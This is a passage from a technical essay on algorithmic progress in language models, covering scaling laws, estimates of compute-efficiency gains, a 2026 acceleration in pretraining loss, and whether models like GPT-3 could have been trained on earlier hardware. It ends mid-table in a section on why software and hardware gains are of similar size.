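The compute used to train language models grew about ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2023. A prominent estimate puts the gain from better algorithms over the same years at 22,000-fold. Later experiments suggest that most of this gain appears only in very large training runs, so a researcher in 2012 who knew the later methods could have obtained only a small part of it.

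### Loss and scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 5% gives 3.0. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over all the tokens of a test text.

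No model can reach zero, because most sentences could continue in several ways. Researchers therefore split the loss into an irreducible part and a reducible part that shrinks as training compute (C) grows:

loss = irreducible loss + A × C^(−α)

This is a scaling law, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. If α is 0.093, ten times the compute lowers the reducible loss by 19%, and halving that loss takes about 1,700 times the compute.

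A better algorithm can lower A or raise α. Lowering only A gives small and large models the same compute-equivalent gain, while raising α makes the gain depend on how much compute the developer uses.

### The estimate from published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard test texts. They fitted a scaling law based on each model's parameters and training tokens, with both multiplied by factors that grow exponentially with publication year. These factors stand for everything that made newer models better at the same size, including cleaner training text.

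In the fitted formula, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months. This is a 2.8-fold gain per year, which produces the total gain of about 22,000-fold. The 95% interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months. Over the same period, a halving time of 14 months would give a total gain of about 300-fold, and one of 5 months would give about 9 million-fold.

The effects of compute and algorithms are also hard to separate in the fit, because both improved over the same years. Suppose a 2015 model has a loss of 4, and a 2020 model with 1,000 times the training compute has a loss of 3. The improvement could come entirely from compute, entirely from newer methods, or from a mixture of the two. A large model built with old methods would settle the question, but developers have little reason to pay for one.

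Whitfill (2025) raised a related objection in *Note on selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress*. Developers may spend more compute on the methods that work best, in which case compute is correlated with a quality that the formula can't account for. According to Gundlach and colleagues, correcting for such correlations might lower the estimate by about an order of magnitude, to roughly 2,000-fold.

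### Testing the changes one at a time

Controlled experiments avoid this problem. Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Modern component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
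| AdamW instead of a simpler rule for adjusting weights | 1.67 |
| A newer way of marking each token's position (rotary encoding) | 1.44 |
| A newer function for the units (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| A newer schedule for shrinking the weight adjustments | Under 1.05 |

The gains were smaller in combination. Undoing four changes made since the original transformer should have made a 3.55-fold difference, but the measured difference was 1.33-fold. The comparison of 21.7 with 7.9, from the same experiments, also includes the switch from the older design to the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to cars. A modern car with a Model T engine might run worse than a Model T did because the parts don't fit together, so the swap would exaggerate how much the modern engine contributed.

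Differences in measurement may explain part of the shortfall. The factors of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to models of many sizes, while the separate gains come from individual training runs. Individual runs give 2.7 for the four later changes together, which is much closer to 3.55, but they give only 5.9 for the whole set, so multiplying the separate gains still overstates the total.

### Why the transformer's advantage grows with compute

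Before the transformer appeared in 2017, many leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size, so information from an early sentence can be lost over many updates. A transformer can look back at every earlier token in its input and learns which ones to use for the next prediction. During training it also processes all the tokens of a passage at once, which suits GPUs, but comparisons in FLOP leave out this advantage of parallel processing.

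Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes on the same web text, and estimated the text's irreducible loss at 1.9. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extending the fitted curves to the compute of 2017 training runs gives a factor of about 77.

One change can produce several different gains. Suppose, as an invented example, that an old method has a reducible loss of 8 × C^(−1/4), where C is compute, and a new one has 8 × C^(−1/3). Halving the reducible loss then takes 16 times the compute with the old method and 8 times with the new one.

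| Reducible loss | Compute, old method | Compute, new method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 256 | 64 | 4 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 512 | 8 |

Both methods are the same in every row, but the gain doubles from one row to the next. Compute rises every year in the published record, so someone who looked only at that record might conclude that researchers were making steady discoveries.

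The real exponents are closer together, at 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, but the LSTM still needs about 31,000 times the compute to halve its reducible loss, compared with 1,700 times for the transformer. The ratio of the exponents implies that the transformer's advantage grows as C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in C. On the fitted curves, the advantage is about 20-fold at the amount of compute AlexNet used in 2012.

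### Accounting for the 22,000-fold gain

The other change that depends on scale is a better way of dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and others, 2020) recommended putting most additional compute into more parameters. Hoffmann and others (2022) found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that parameters and training tokens should grow about equally, and they trained a model called Chinchilla on that principle.

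With 10^22 FLOP of training compute, the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive from Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 41 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion tokens. Their version of the Chinchilla rule gives about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens. A model sized by the Kaplan formula would need more than three times as much compute to reach the same loss as the Chinchilla model. The gain from the Chinchilla rule grows with larger training runs.

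Gundlach and colleagues then combined their results at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023 compute budgets:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, using Kaplan's rule | 352 |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Changes whose gain does not depend on scale | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,360 |

The first two rows supply 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The third includes a factor of 2 from earlier studies of mixture-of-experts models. The total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better training text, better ways of splitting words into tokens, or many small untested improvements might explain the gap.

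At 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, the total gain may be only about 20-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with a 32-fold hardware gain over ten years, based on doubling every two years. But the comparison depends on how hardware progress is measured. At the slower rate that AI Impacts reported for compute per dollar after 2011, hardware gained at most tenfold in a decade. The 20-fold estimate also leaves out the uncertain gains from text and tokens. Including them raises the total at small scale to about 76-fold, which is still nearly 300 times smaller than the estimate from published models.

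### How far the small experiments reach

All of this evidence comes from very small models. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and, by the rule of thumb, took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train. The 2023 figures therefore extend the curves to about 65,000 times that much compute. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 GPUs.

Small errors in the exponents greatly affect the total over such a large range of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to about 36,000. The two algorithmic changes that depend on scale still accounted for most of the total.

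The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. On the other hand, a test on passages of only 128 tokens gives the transformer little chance to benefit from its access to distant text. It is also unclear which developers followed Kaplan's rule, so the gain from abandoning it is partly hypothetical.

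The finding that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale seems more secure than the estimate of how much it grows. An earlier study of speech models also found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs did. If the advantage did not grow, it would be hard to explain why the measured algorithmic changes add up to so little in small models.

Because algorithmic gains depend on scale, an annual rate of algorithmic progress is hard to interpret. If a developer trained the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute, its algorithmic gain would grow by about 63% a year measured against an LSTM, but stay at about a factor of 2 measured against an ordinary transformer. The developer would have introduced no new algorithms, so the 63% trend would be a poor basis for predicting them.

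### Better training text

Formulas that use the date as a proxy for algorithms also count gains from better data as algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the two by training combinations of model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. The designs ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model. They compared the results using scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text.

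At 10^19 FLOP, training on the newer text improved compute efficiency 12-fold, and the newer model designs improved it 3.7-fold. These gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a reasonable total of about 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

The 2019 collection held only about 9 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Later collections drew on much more of the web. Their makers also trained programs to pick out the text that would help a model most, so part of the gain from data came from better software.

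These shares may not apply to the largest models. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of training text matters most when a model has little capacity, whereas a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also think that measuring efficiency leaves out the main value of new designs, many of which stopped large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory. Such a design saves little compute in a small model but lets a developer use compute that would otherwise be wasted.

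### Estimates from benchmarks and prices

Loss measures progress only in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers or actions. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

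Benchmarks can capture that kind of progress, but most become too easy within a few years. To get around this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Each model has a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and the predicted score follows an S-shaped curve that reaches 50% where the two are equal. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. GPT-4o and o3 are 0.74 units apart, so a change that hardly shows in the loss amounted to more than a year of progress at that rate. The study's estimates of algorithmic progress are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

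*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three similar estimates. Epoch AI estimated a halving time of eight months from published models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. *Price of Progress* estimates that algorithms improved about threefold a year, based on the falling price of reaching a given performance after dividing out the fall in hardware prices. It uses only open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices.

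The overall price has fallen much faster. Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The rate for a single test can be far from that average. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months, a 750-fold drop, or more than 80-fold a year.

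These are the costs of running a model, which a developer can lower by spending more on training. Patel and Han report that leading developers train on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run. A fall in price can therefore come partly from a rise in training compute.

A much higher estimate, 16- to 60-fold a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. The analysis tracks how the least training compute used to reach each level of capability fell over time. A commenter on the forum version objected that the result depends largely on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely believed to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later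 models could match them with much less compute without any new discovery.

| Source | What it compares | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Designs and text at 10^19 FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Extrapolated experiments, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| *Price of Progress* | Price of using open models, less hardware gains | 3 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss of published models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 |
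| Amodei | Guess for 2025 | 4 |
| Epoch AI | Price of a given benchmark score, all causes | 13 |
| MIRI | Least training compute for a capability already reached | 16–60 |

The first five rows are the best guide to how fast training methods improved, and they suggest a roughly two- to fourfold improvement a year in large training runs. The last two rows instead show how soon others can afford what a leading developer has already achieved.

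None of the first five covers 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up by April on three of four measures of capability. It attributes this to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that switching to such models is equivalent to using ten times the pretraining compute, though it requires much more inference compute.

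### The acceleration in 2026

Pretraining has since sped up as well. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI code kept out of training.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 of these models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They fitted two straight lines to the losses and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token therefore rose by about 2% a year (in relative terms) before the change, and at a rate of 17% a year after it.

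An ordinary scaling law predicts the opposite. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same percentage of the reducible loss, so the absolute drop shrinks as the loss declines. If the same law held throughout, effective compute must have grown more than seven times as fast after the break as before it, measured in orders of magnitude.

The factor of 7.1 combines the effects of larger training runs, better methods and better data. OpenAI's chart doesn't show how much of the gain came from algorithms, because it gives the date of each model but not its training compute. Raschka wished for the same chart with training FLOP in place of dates.

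Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that prediction had improved little before the break. GPT-5.2 predicted the code only slightly better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, did about as well as the later GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 took much less compute to train, the similar result reflects better algorithms, but the published losses don't show whether it did.

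In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for the break. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its technical problems, applied its accumulated improvements together, and then used computing power it already had for several larger training runs, so progress that would normally have been gradual appeared within a few months.

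Judging roughly from the fitted slopes, a backlog might explain much of the sevenfold change but probably not all of it. The loss fell by about 0.12 in nine months at the later rate, compared with 0.07 in the three years or so before the break. Spread evenly over the period, the whole decline since early 2024 comes to about 0.06 a year, which is still almost three times the earlier slope.

The size of the break is also uncertain. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. It also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can change the average loss per token even if the predictions are equally good. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. In December, Anthropic released its own plot of loss against time in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities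 for pacing the frontier*.

Companies could separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute with an additional training run. Davidson (2026) describes how in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, using invented numbers. Suppose a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, the algorithmic gain appears to be about 3.3-fold.

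The company can then train a model with the 2026 methods on only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this smaller model, the new methods give a 2.5-fold efficiency gain without an increase in compute. The rest of the apparent gain depends on the larger budget. Davidson expects the difference to be small for models only a year apart, and has asked companies to publish the figures.

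## Could language models have been trained earlier?

GPT-3, the language model OpenAI published in May 2020, could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its input, without further training. If a laboratory had received a complete description of GPT-3 in 2000, it would have had no computer fast enough to train the model. The affordability test can estimate how long the laboratory would have had to wait.

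### GPT-3 on the largest computers

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, report that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb, its training compute was

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so finishing training within a year takes a sustained 10^16 FLOP/s. A computer that runs at 30% of its peak speed therefore needs a peak of about 3.3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 33 petaflop/s.

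The first supercomputer above that mark was China's Tianhe-2, which led TOP500's *June 2013* (2013) ranking with a peak of 54.9 petaflop/s. Titan, an American machine in second place, peaked at 27.1. Tianhe-2 could have trained GPT-3 in about seven months. The hardware existed seven years before the model, but the practical lag was closer to six years because Tianhe-2 did not begin trial operations until April 2014.

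Memory would not have been an obstacle. The usual training method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, or 2.8 TB for GPT-3, and Tianhe-2 had about 500 times that much memory.

The price is less certain. *China's Supercomputing Strategy Called Out* (Trader, 2014) gives 2.4 billion yuan ($390 million), plus $65,000 to $100,000 a day for electricity, while the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2013) put the cost at $100 million. At the higher price, and assuming the machine lasted five years, seven months of use would have cost $60–70 million, including electricity.

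Public supercomputers also serve many projects at once, and a team with a tenth of Tianhe-2 would have needed six years to train GPT-3. But Trader reports that the machine's first 120 clients used only 34% of its capacity. The idle two-thirds could have trained GPT-3 in about 11 months.

Communication between chips could have slowed the training. The chips have to exchange intermediate results while processing each batch of text, then combine their adjustments to the model. Tianhe-2 reached 62% of its peak speed on the TOP500 test, which also requires processors to exchange data, so 30% of peak seems reasonable for a carefully written training program. At 10%, the run would have taken nearly two years.

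### The same calculation with graphics cards

TOP500 measures speed on 64-bit numbers, but language models train well with 32 bits or fewer. Depending on the processor, using shorter numbers may not increase speed at all or may increase it greatly. The GTX 580, the graphics card used to train AlexNet, has a peak of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, eight times its 64-bit speed. Ranking computers by 64-bit speed therefore understates how much cheap hardware was available for neural networks.

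About 21,000 of these cards, running at 30% of their peak speed, could have trained GPT-3 in a year. That utilization is realistic for the card itself, since AlexNet's training averaged about 31%. At $500 each, the cards would have cost around $10 million in early 2011, more than nine years before GPT-3. Host computers, networking and electricity might have doubled or tripled that cost.

A smaller model could have been trained much sooner. A version of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, close to GPT-2's 1.5 billion, took 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP to train. Training it in one year would require a machine with a peak of about 250 trillion FLOP/s. IBM's BlueGene/L passed that level between June and November 2005, and TOP500's *November 2005* (2005) lists its peak as 367 trillion FLOP/s. GPT-2 came out 13 years later, in February 2019.

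Even this date may be too late, because later methods need far less compute. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy describes a January 2026 training run that passed GPT-2's average score on 22 benchmarks. It took three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips and cost $73. At their full speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s each, the chips could have done at most 9 × 10^19 FLOP in that time. Japan's Earth Simulator, the fastest computer of 2002, could have done as much in under three months.

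| Target | Training compute (FLOP) | Large enough supercomputer | GTX 580 cards for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, as OpenAI trained it | 3.15 × 10^23 | June 2013 | 21,000 |
| GPT-2-sized model, 2020 methods | 2.4 × 10^21 | November 2005 | 160 |
| GPT-2's benchmark score, 2026 methods | At most 9 × 10^19 | By 2002 | 6 |

According to the last row's figures, GPT-2 lagged the largest machines by at least 17 years. By 2011 a hobbyist with about $3,000 could have bought six graphics cards with enough arithmetic speed, although at 3 GB of memory each they might not have held the model. But Karpathy's savings came partly from better training text, and nobody could have filtered text the same way in 2002, because its makers selected it from the web with the help of a much later language model.

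### GPT-4 on the hardware of 2012

Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, asked how large a model AlexNet's graphics cards could have trained with an unlimited budget. Their simulator can divide the work among chips in three ways: giving different text to separate copies of the model, assigning different layers to different chips, and splitting the calculations within a layer. It then estimates how much time the chips would spend moving data and searches for the most efficient combination of the three.

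The largest run that could finish in three months while keeping the cards above 80% of their achievable utilization was 10^26 FLOP. It would have taken 16 million cards, arranged as 1,024 copies of the model, with 32 groups of layers in each copy and 512 cards working on each group. At $300 each, the cards would have cost about $5 billion, compared with about $400 million for the processors in the cluster that trained GPT-4.

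GPT-4 would have cost less to train than the simulated run. Epoch AI's database *Compute-intensive models* puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the simulated run's. If the number of cards shrinks in proportion, GPT-4 would have needed about 3.4 million cards, costing roughly $1 billion.

These figures depend on Erdil and Besiroglu's guesses that messages between cards are delayed by 5 millionths of a second and that a card can sustain 85% of its peak speed. The simulator also assumes ideal conditions, but if each card lasted five years on average, one of the 16 million would fail every ten seconds. At about 250 watts each, the cards would have drawn 4 gigawatts, more than 200 times as much as Tianhe-2.

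The estimate for GPT-3 needs much less faith, since 21,000 cards is about 0.1% of the simulated cluster.

### A transformer on a PDP-11

In 2026 the programmer dbrll published *ATTN/11*, a transformer with 1,216 parameters that trains in 32 KB of memory on a PDP-11/34A, a 1970s minicomputer. It learns to reverse a sequence of eight digits.

Reversing a sequence of digits suits attention, the component that lets a transformer use information from other tokens in its input. The model must copy the last digit into the first place whatever that digit is, so it has to learn to select tokens by position alone. dbrll could therefore leave out most of the other parts of a modern transformer.

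The first version, written in Fortran, would have taken about 6.5 hours to train. Setting a separate learning rate for each part of the model cut this to an estimated 2.5 hours. The final version is written in assembly language, uses whole-number arithmetic, and looks up exponentials in a table instead of calculating them. It learned the task perfectly in 5.5 minutes.

The experiment shows that 1970s hardware could run the algorithm, but not that it would have been useful, since a few lines of ordinary code can reverse a list without training. A useful language model has to learn how thousands of words combine, which takes far more parameters and text. By the rule of thumb, the PDP-11 run took about 20 million operations. At the same pace, 9 × 10^19 FLOP would take more than 40 million years. The project also benefited from hindsight, because dbrll worked out the arithmetic in a modern programming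 framework with help from AI tools.

On Hacker News, the same programmer estimated that a 1984 Cray X-MP supercomputer could have trained a language model with 7 to 10 million parameters in about six months. The arithmetic is plausible, since a billion FLOP/s for half a year gives 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP, enough to train 10 million parameters on about 260 million tokens. But the Brown Corpus, then a standard collection of English text for computers, had only about a million words.

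### Whether there was enough text

By 2006, a search company could probably have collected the 300 billion tokens of text used to train GPT-3. That year, Google released counts of word sequences from about a trillion words of web pages. A lack of text would not have stopped such a company from training GPT-3 in 2011 or 2013, though it would have had to remove duplicates and junk without the tools that later developers had. A university group would have found it harder to collect so much text.

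In 2012, a company with $5 billion to spend on graphics cards might still have run short of text for a model at GPT-4's scale. It would then have had to train a larger model on less text, which would have been less efficient. The estimates in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* imply that a run of 10^26 FLOP should use between 20 and 37 trillion tokens, depending on how the researchers fitted the curve. That is at least 15 times the size of Google's 2006 collection. Developers now have that much text. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists open models with only 1 to 4 billion parameters that trained on 9 to 36 trillion tokens.

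### Whether ideas or compute came first

The PDP-11 programmer concluded on Hacker News that "The hardware was never the bottleneck, the ideas were," and there is good evidence that this was true in the years just before GPT-3. According to Epoch AI, the first models to use more than 10^23 FLOP were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, and no language model used a similar amount until 2020. DeepMind was therefore training Go programs with nearly as much compute as GPT-3 used three years later.

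The lack of modern programming tools was a smaller obstacle than it might seem. Tianhe-2's users had to write their own programs, and the frameworks that now handle most of the work of training a neural network did not exist in 2011. But *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes a program by Karpathy that trains the smallest version of GPT-2 with about 4,000 lines of fairly low-level code. A skilled team could have written something similar for the graphics cards of 2011, though making it run across thousands of cards would have taken much more effort.

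The opposing view is that researchers needed cheap compute to find the ideas and recognize which were good. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) compared designs by training models with 1.3 billion parameters on 112 billion tokens. Reliably measuring whether a model did better than chance on tasks it had not trained for required training runs of this size. Each run took about 9 × 10^20 FLOP. BlueGene/L would have needed three months per run in 2005, and Tianhe-2 about 15 hours in 2013.

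Researchers can learn a lot from smaller tests. Karpathy tries many ideas on a model that trains in about five minutes. BlueGene/L could have run the same test in six hours or less. Many, but not all, of the ideas also work in larger models. The transformer might have looked unpromising in a small test, because its advantage over older designs is small at low compute.

OpenAI also had evidence that a large model would be worth the money. Brown and colleagues report that the largest transformers had grown in steps from 100 million parameters to 17 billion, with better results each time. Research on scaling laws suggested that the improvement would continue. In 2011, someone proposing to spend $20 million or $30 million on a language model would have had no such evidence.

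However, a small language model would have been affordable much earlier. GPT-2's smallest version has 124 million parameters, and Karpathy trained his copy on 10 billion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. Twenty GTX 580s, costing $10,000 in total, could have done that in nine days in 2011. An ordinary research group could have afforded this and used the results to argue for a larger budget.

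Compute is therefore most likely to have been the limit before about 2010, when a single informative experiment could occupy the world's fastest computer for months. After that, a well-funded laboratory could have paid for both the experiments and the final training run, and most of the remaining delay came from missing ideas and doubt that larger models would be worth the cost.

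## Why software gains and hardware gains are often of similar size

Better software and faster hardware have both greatly improved solvers, chess programs and language models, often by similar amounts. This is surprising, because a few huge companies make chips, while many small groups of researchers and programmers develop algorithms. Robin Hanson pointed out this similarity in 2013 in *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. If the two rates are linked, forecasters cannot assume that software would keep improving at its usual pace after hardware stopped improving.

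### Grace's survey of six domains

Grace found that algorithmic gains were roughly 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains. Hanson treats this as a comparison of growth rates. On that reading, if hardware made a task 1,000 times faster, better algorithms made it another 30 to 1,000 times faster.

Grace mostly estimated software's contribution by subtracting an estimate of hardware's contribution from the total improvement in a field. If the hardware estimate is too high, the software estimate is therefore too low by the same amount, and vice versa. The method also tends to count gains that needed both a new program and a new machine as software gains.

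Factoring shows how hard it can be to separate software gains from hardware gains. Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it, which is difficult for large numbers. The record rose from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 around 2010, or 5.5 digits a year. But the computation used to set a record also grew about 10,000-fold after 1990, and Grace could not say how much of the progress came from hardware.

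At 5.5 digits a year, the record in 1990 would have been about 112 digits. By the standard formula for the quadratic sieve, a leading method of the time, factoring a 222-digit number takes about 100 million times as much computation as factoring a 112-digit one. The record-setters used only 10,000 times as much, so better algorithms reduced the computation needed by a factor of roughly 10,000. By this rough estimate, software and extra computation contributed about equally, though some of the extra computation came from using more machines for longer.

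Grace relied on other people's estimates for scientific computing. The last two rows of this table come from passages that Hanson quotes from a draft of the survey.

| Task | Period | Gain from hardware | Gain from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating fusion plasmas | – | About half | About half |
| Simulating simple models of magnets | 1970–1995 | 1,000-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Solving large, sparse sets of equations | 25 years | 10,000-fold | 1 million-fold |
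| Simulating many bodies that attract each other | 30 years | 10 million-fold | 10 billion-fold |

Algorithms did at least as well as hardware in every row, which is better than Grace's overall figure. The way the examples were chosen probably explains much of the difference. The first two rows come from a 2004 report that argued for more support for large simulations, and Grace suspects that its examples were chosen because they showed fast progress. Grace trusts contests more, because their organizers choose the problems before anyone knows the results. In contests for logic solvers, performance improved by only 5–15% a year, while surveys whose problems were chosen afterwards showed much faster progress.

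### Algorithms in textbooks

Sherry and Thompson (2021) used a broader sample in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*. They collected the problems that 57 textbooks treated as important and traced the methods for solving them through 1,137 research papers. This gave them 113 families of algorithms, each for a single problem. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem.

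One family of algorithms finds which stretch of neighbouring entries in a list has the largest total. The obvious method, from 1977, takes about n³ steps for a list of n entries. By 1982 researchers had a method that takes about n steps. The newer method takes about a million times fewer steps on a list of 1,000 entries, and about a trillion times fewer on a list of a million.

| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
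|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Just under half of the algorithm families barely improved, even on large problems. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, because the number of steps grew exponentially with problem size under the old method and much more slowly under the new one. The median family would have kept up with hardware only on problems with about a trillion entries. Software gains similar in size to hardware gains are therefore not typical of individual algorithms, though they can appear in an average or in a few well-known examples.

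Hardware improved smoothly, but these algorithms improved in large, rare jumps, averaging 1.44 improvements per family after the first algorithm. Grace found fairly smooth progress, perhaps because working programs combine many small changes that Sherry and Thompson's measure leaves out.

Sherry and Thompson's measure also ignores constant factors, so an algorithm that always takes 100n steps counts the same as one that takes n. They checked whether this mattered for the 65% of algorithm families where they could reconstruct the steps and found almost no effect on the results.

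When an exact answer isn't necessary, accepting an approximate one can save far more computing time than any hardware upgrade. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a set of stops. Finding the exact solution for one case with 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. An approximate method can handle 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one.

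Few problems benefit this much from approximation. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026) studied 118 problems in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* and found that approximation had significantly improved the growth rate for only about a fifth of them. At the specific sizes and error levels they tested, 85–90% of problems had no noticeable speedup. But between a quarter and a third of the problems that take exponential time to solve exactly have approximate methods that avoid exponential growth.

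### How firm the supposed limits are

According to earlier research that Li and colleagues cite, about half of the textbook problems already have exact algorithms whose growth rate is the best possible. This would explain much of the stagnation that Sherry and Thompson found. But computer scientists have sometimes been wrong about which limits are real.

Until 1960, many mathematicians believed that the multiplication method taught in schools was essentially the fastest. Then Anatoly Karatsuba found a faster one. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers takes a million single-digit multiplications with the school method but fewer than 57,000 with Karatsuba's, according to Scientific American.

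Later methods reduced the work of multiplying two n-digit numbers to about n log n steps. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that takes slightly fewer. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, David Harvey (2026) writes that the old bound was "widely believed to be optimal", whereas most of the other surprising results OpenAI released with the algorithm were already thought to be true.

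In November OpenAI proved a similar result for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method, from 1965, also takes about n log n operations. The new proof shows that about n√(log n) are enough, and that no method in the standard theoretical model can do much better. Earlier proofs that n log n was necessary relied on extra restrictions (Maier 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*). One from 1973 assumed that the method never multiplies by a number larger than one.

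Researchers had also been too optimistic about some limits. The obvious method for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps, and many experts expected the exponent to fall eventually to 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues expressing "extreme confidence" in this. OpenAI has now proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4.

These discoveries show that a widely believed limit can be wrong, but they do not provide the kind of practical gain that Grace measured. For a signal with a million samples, the new Fourier method could save at most a factor of four or five, and Maier expects constant factors and the overhead of moving data to cancel any real saving. *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth, 2026) calls most of the recent AI-generated algorithms "galactic", meaning that they beat existing methods only on problems too large to matter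 in practice.

### Four explanations

Several explanations could account for the similar rates. They make different predictions about how new programs would perform on old machines and what would happen if hardware stopped improving.

| Explanation | A new program on an old machine | If hardware stops improving |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas arrive independently, at a similar pace | Has its full advantage | Software progress continues |
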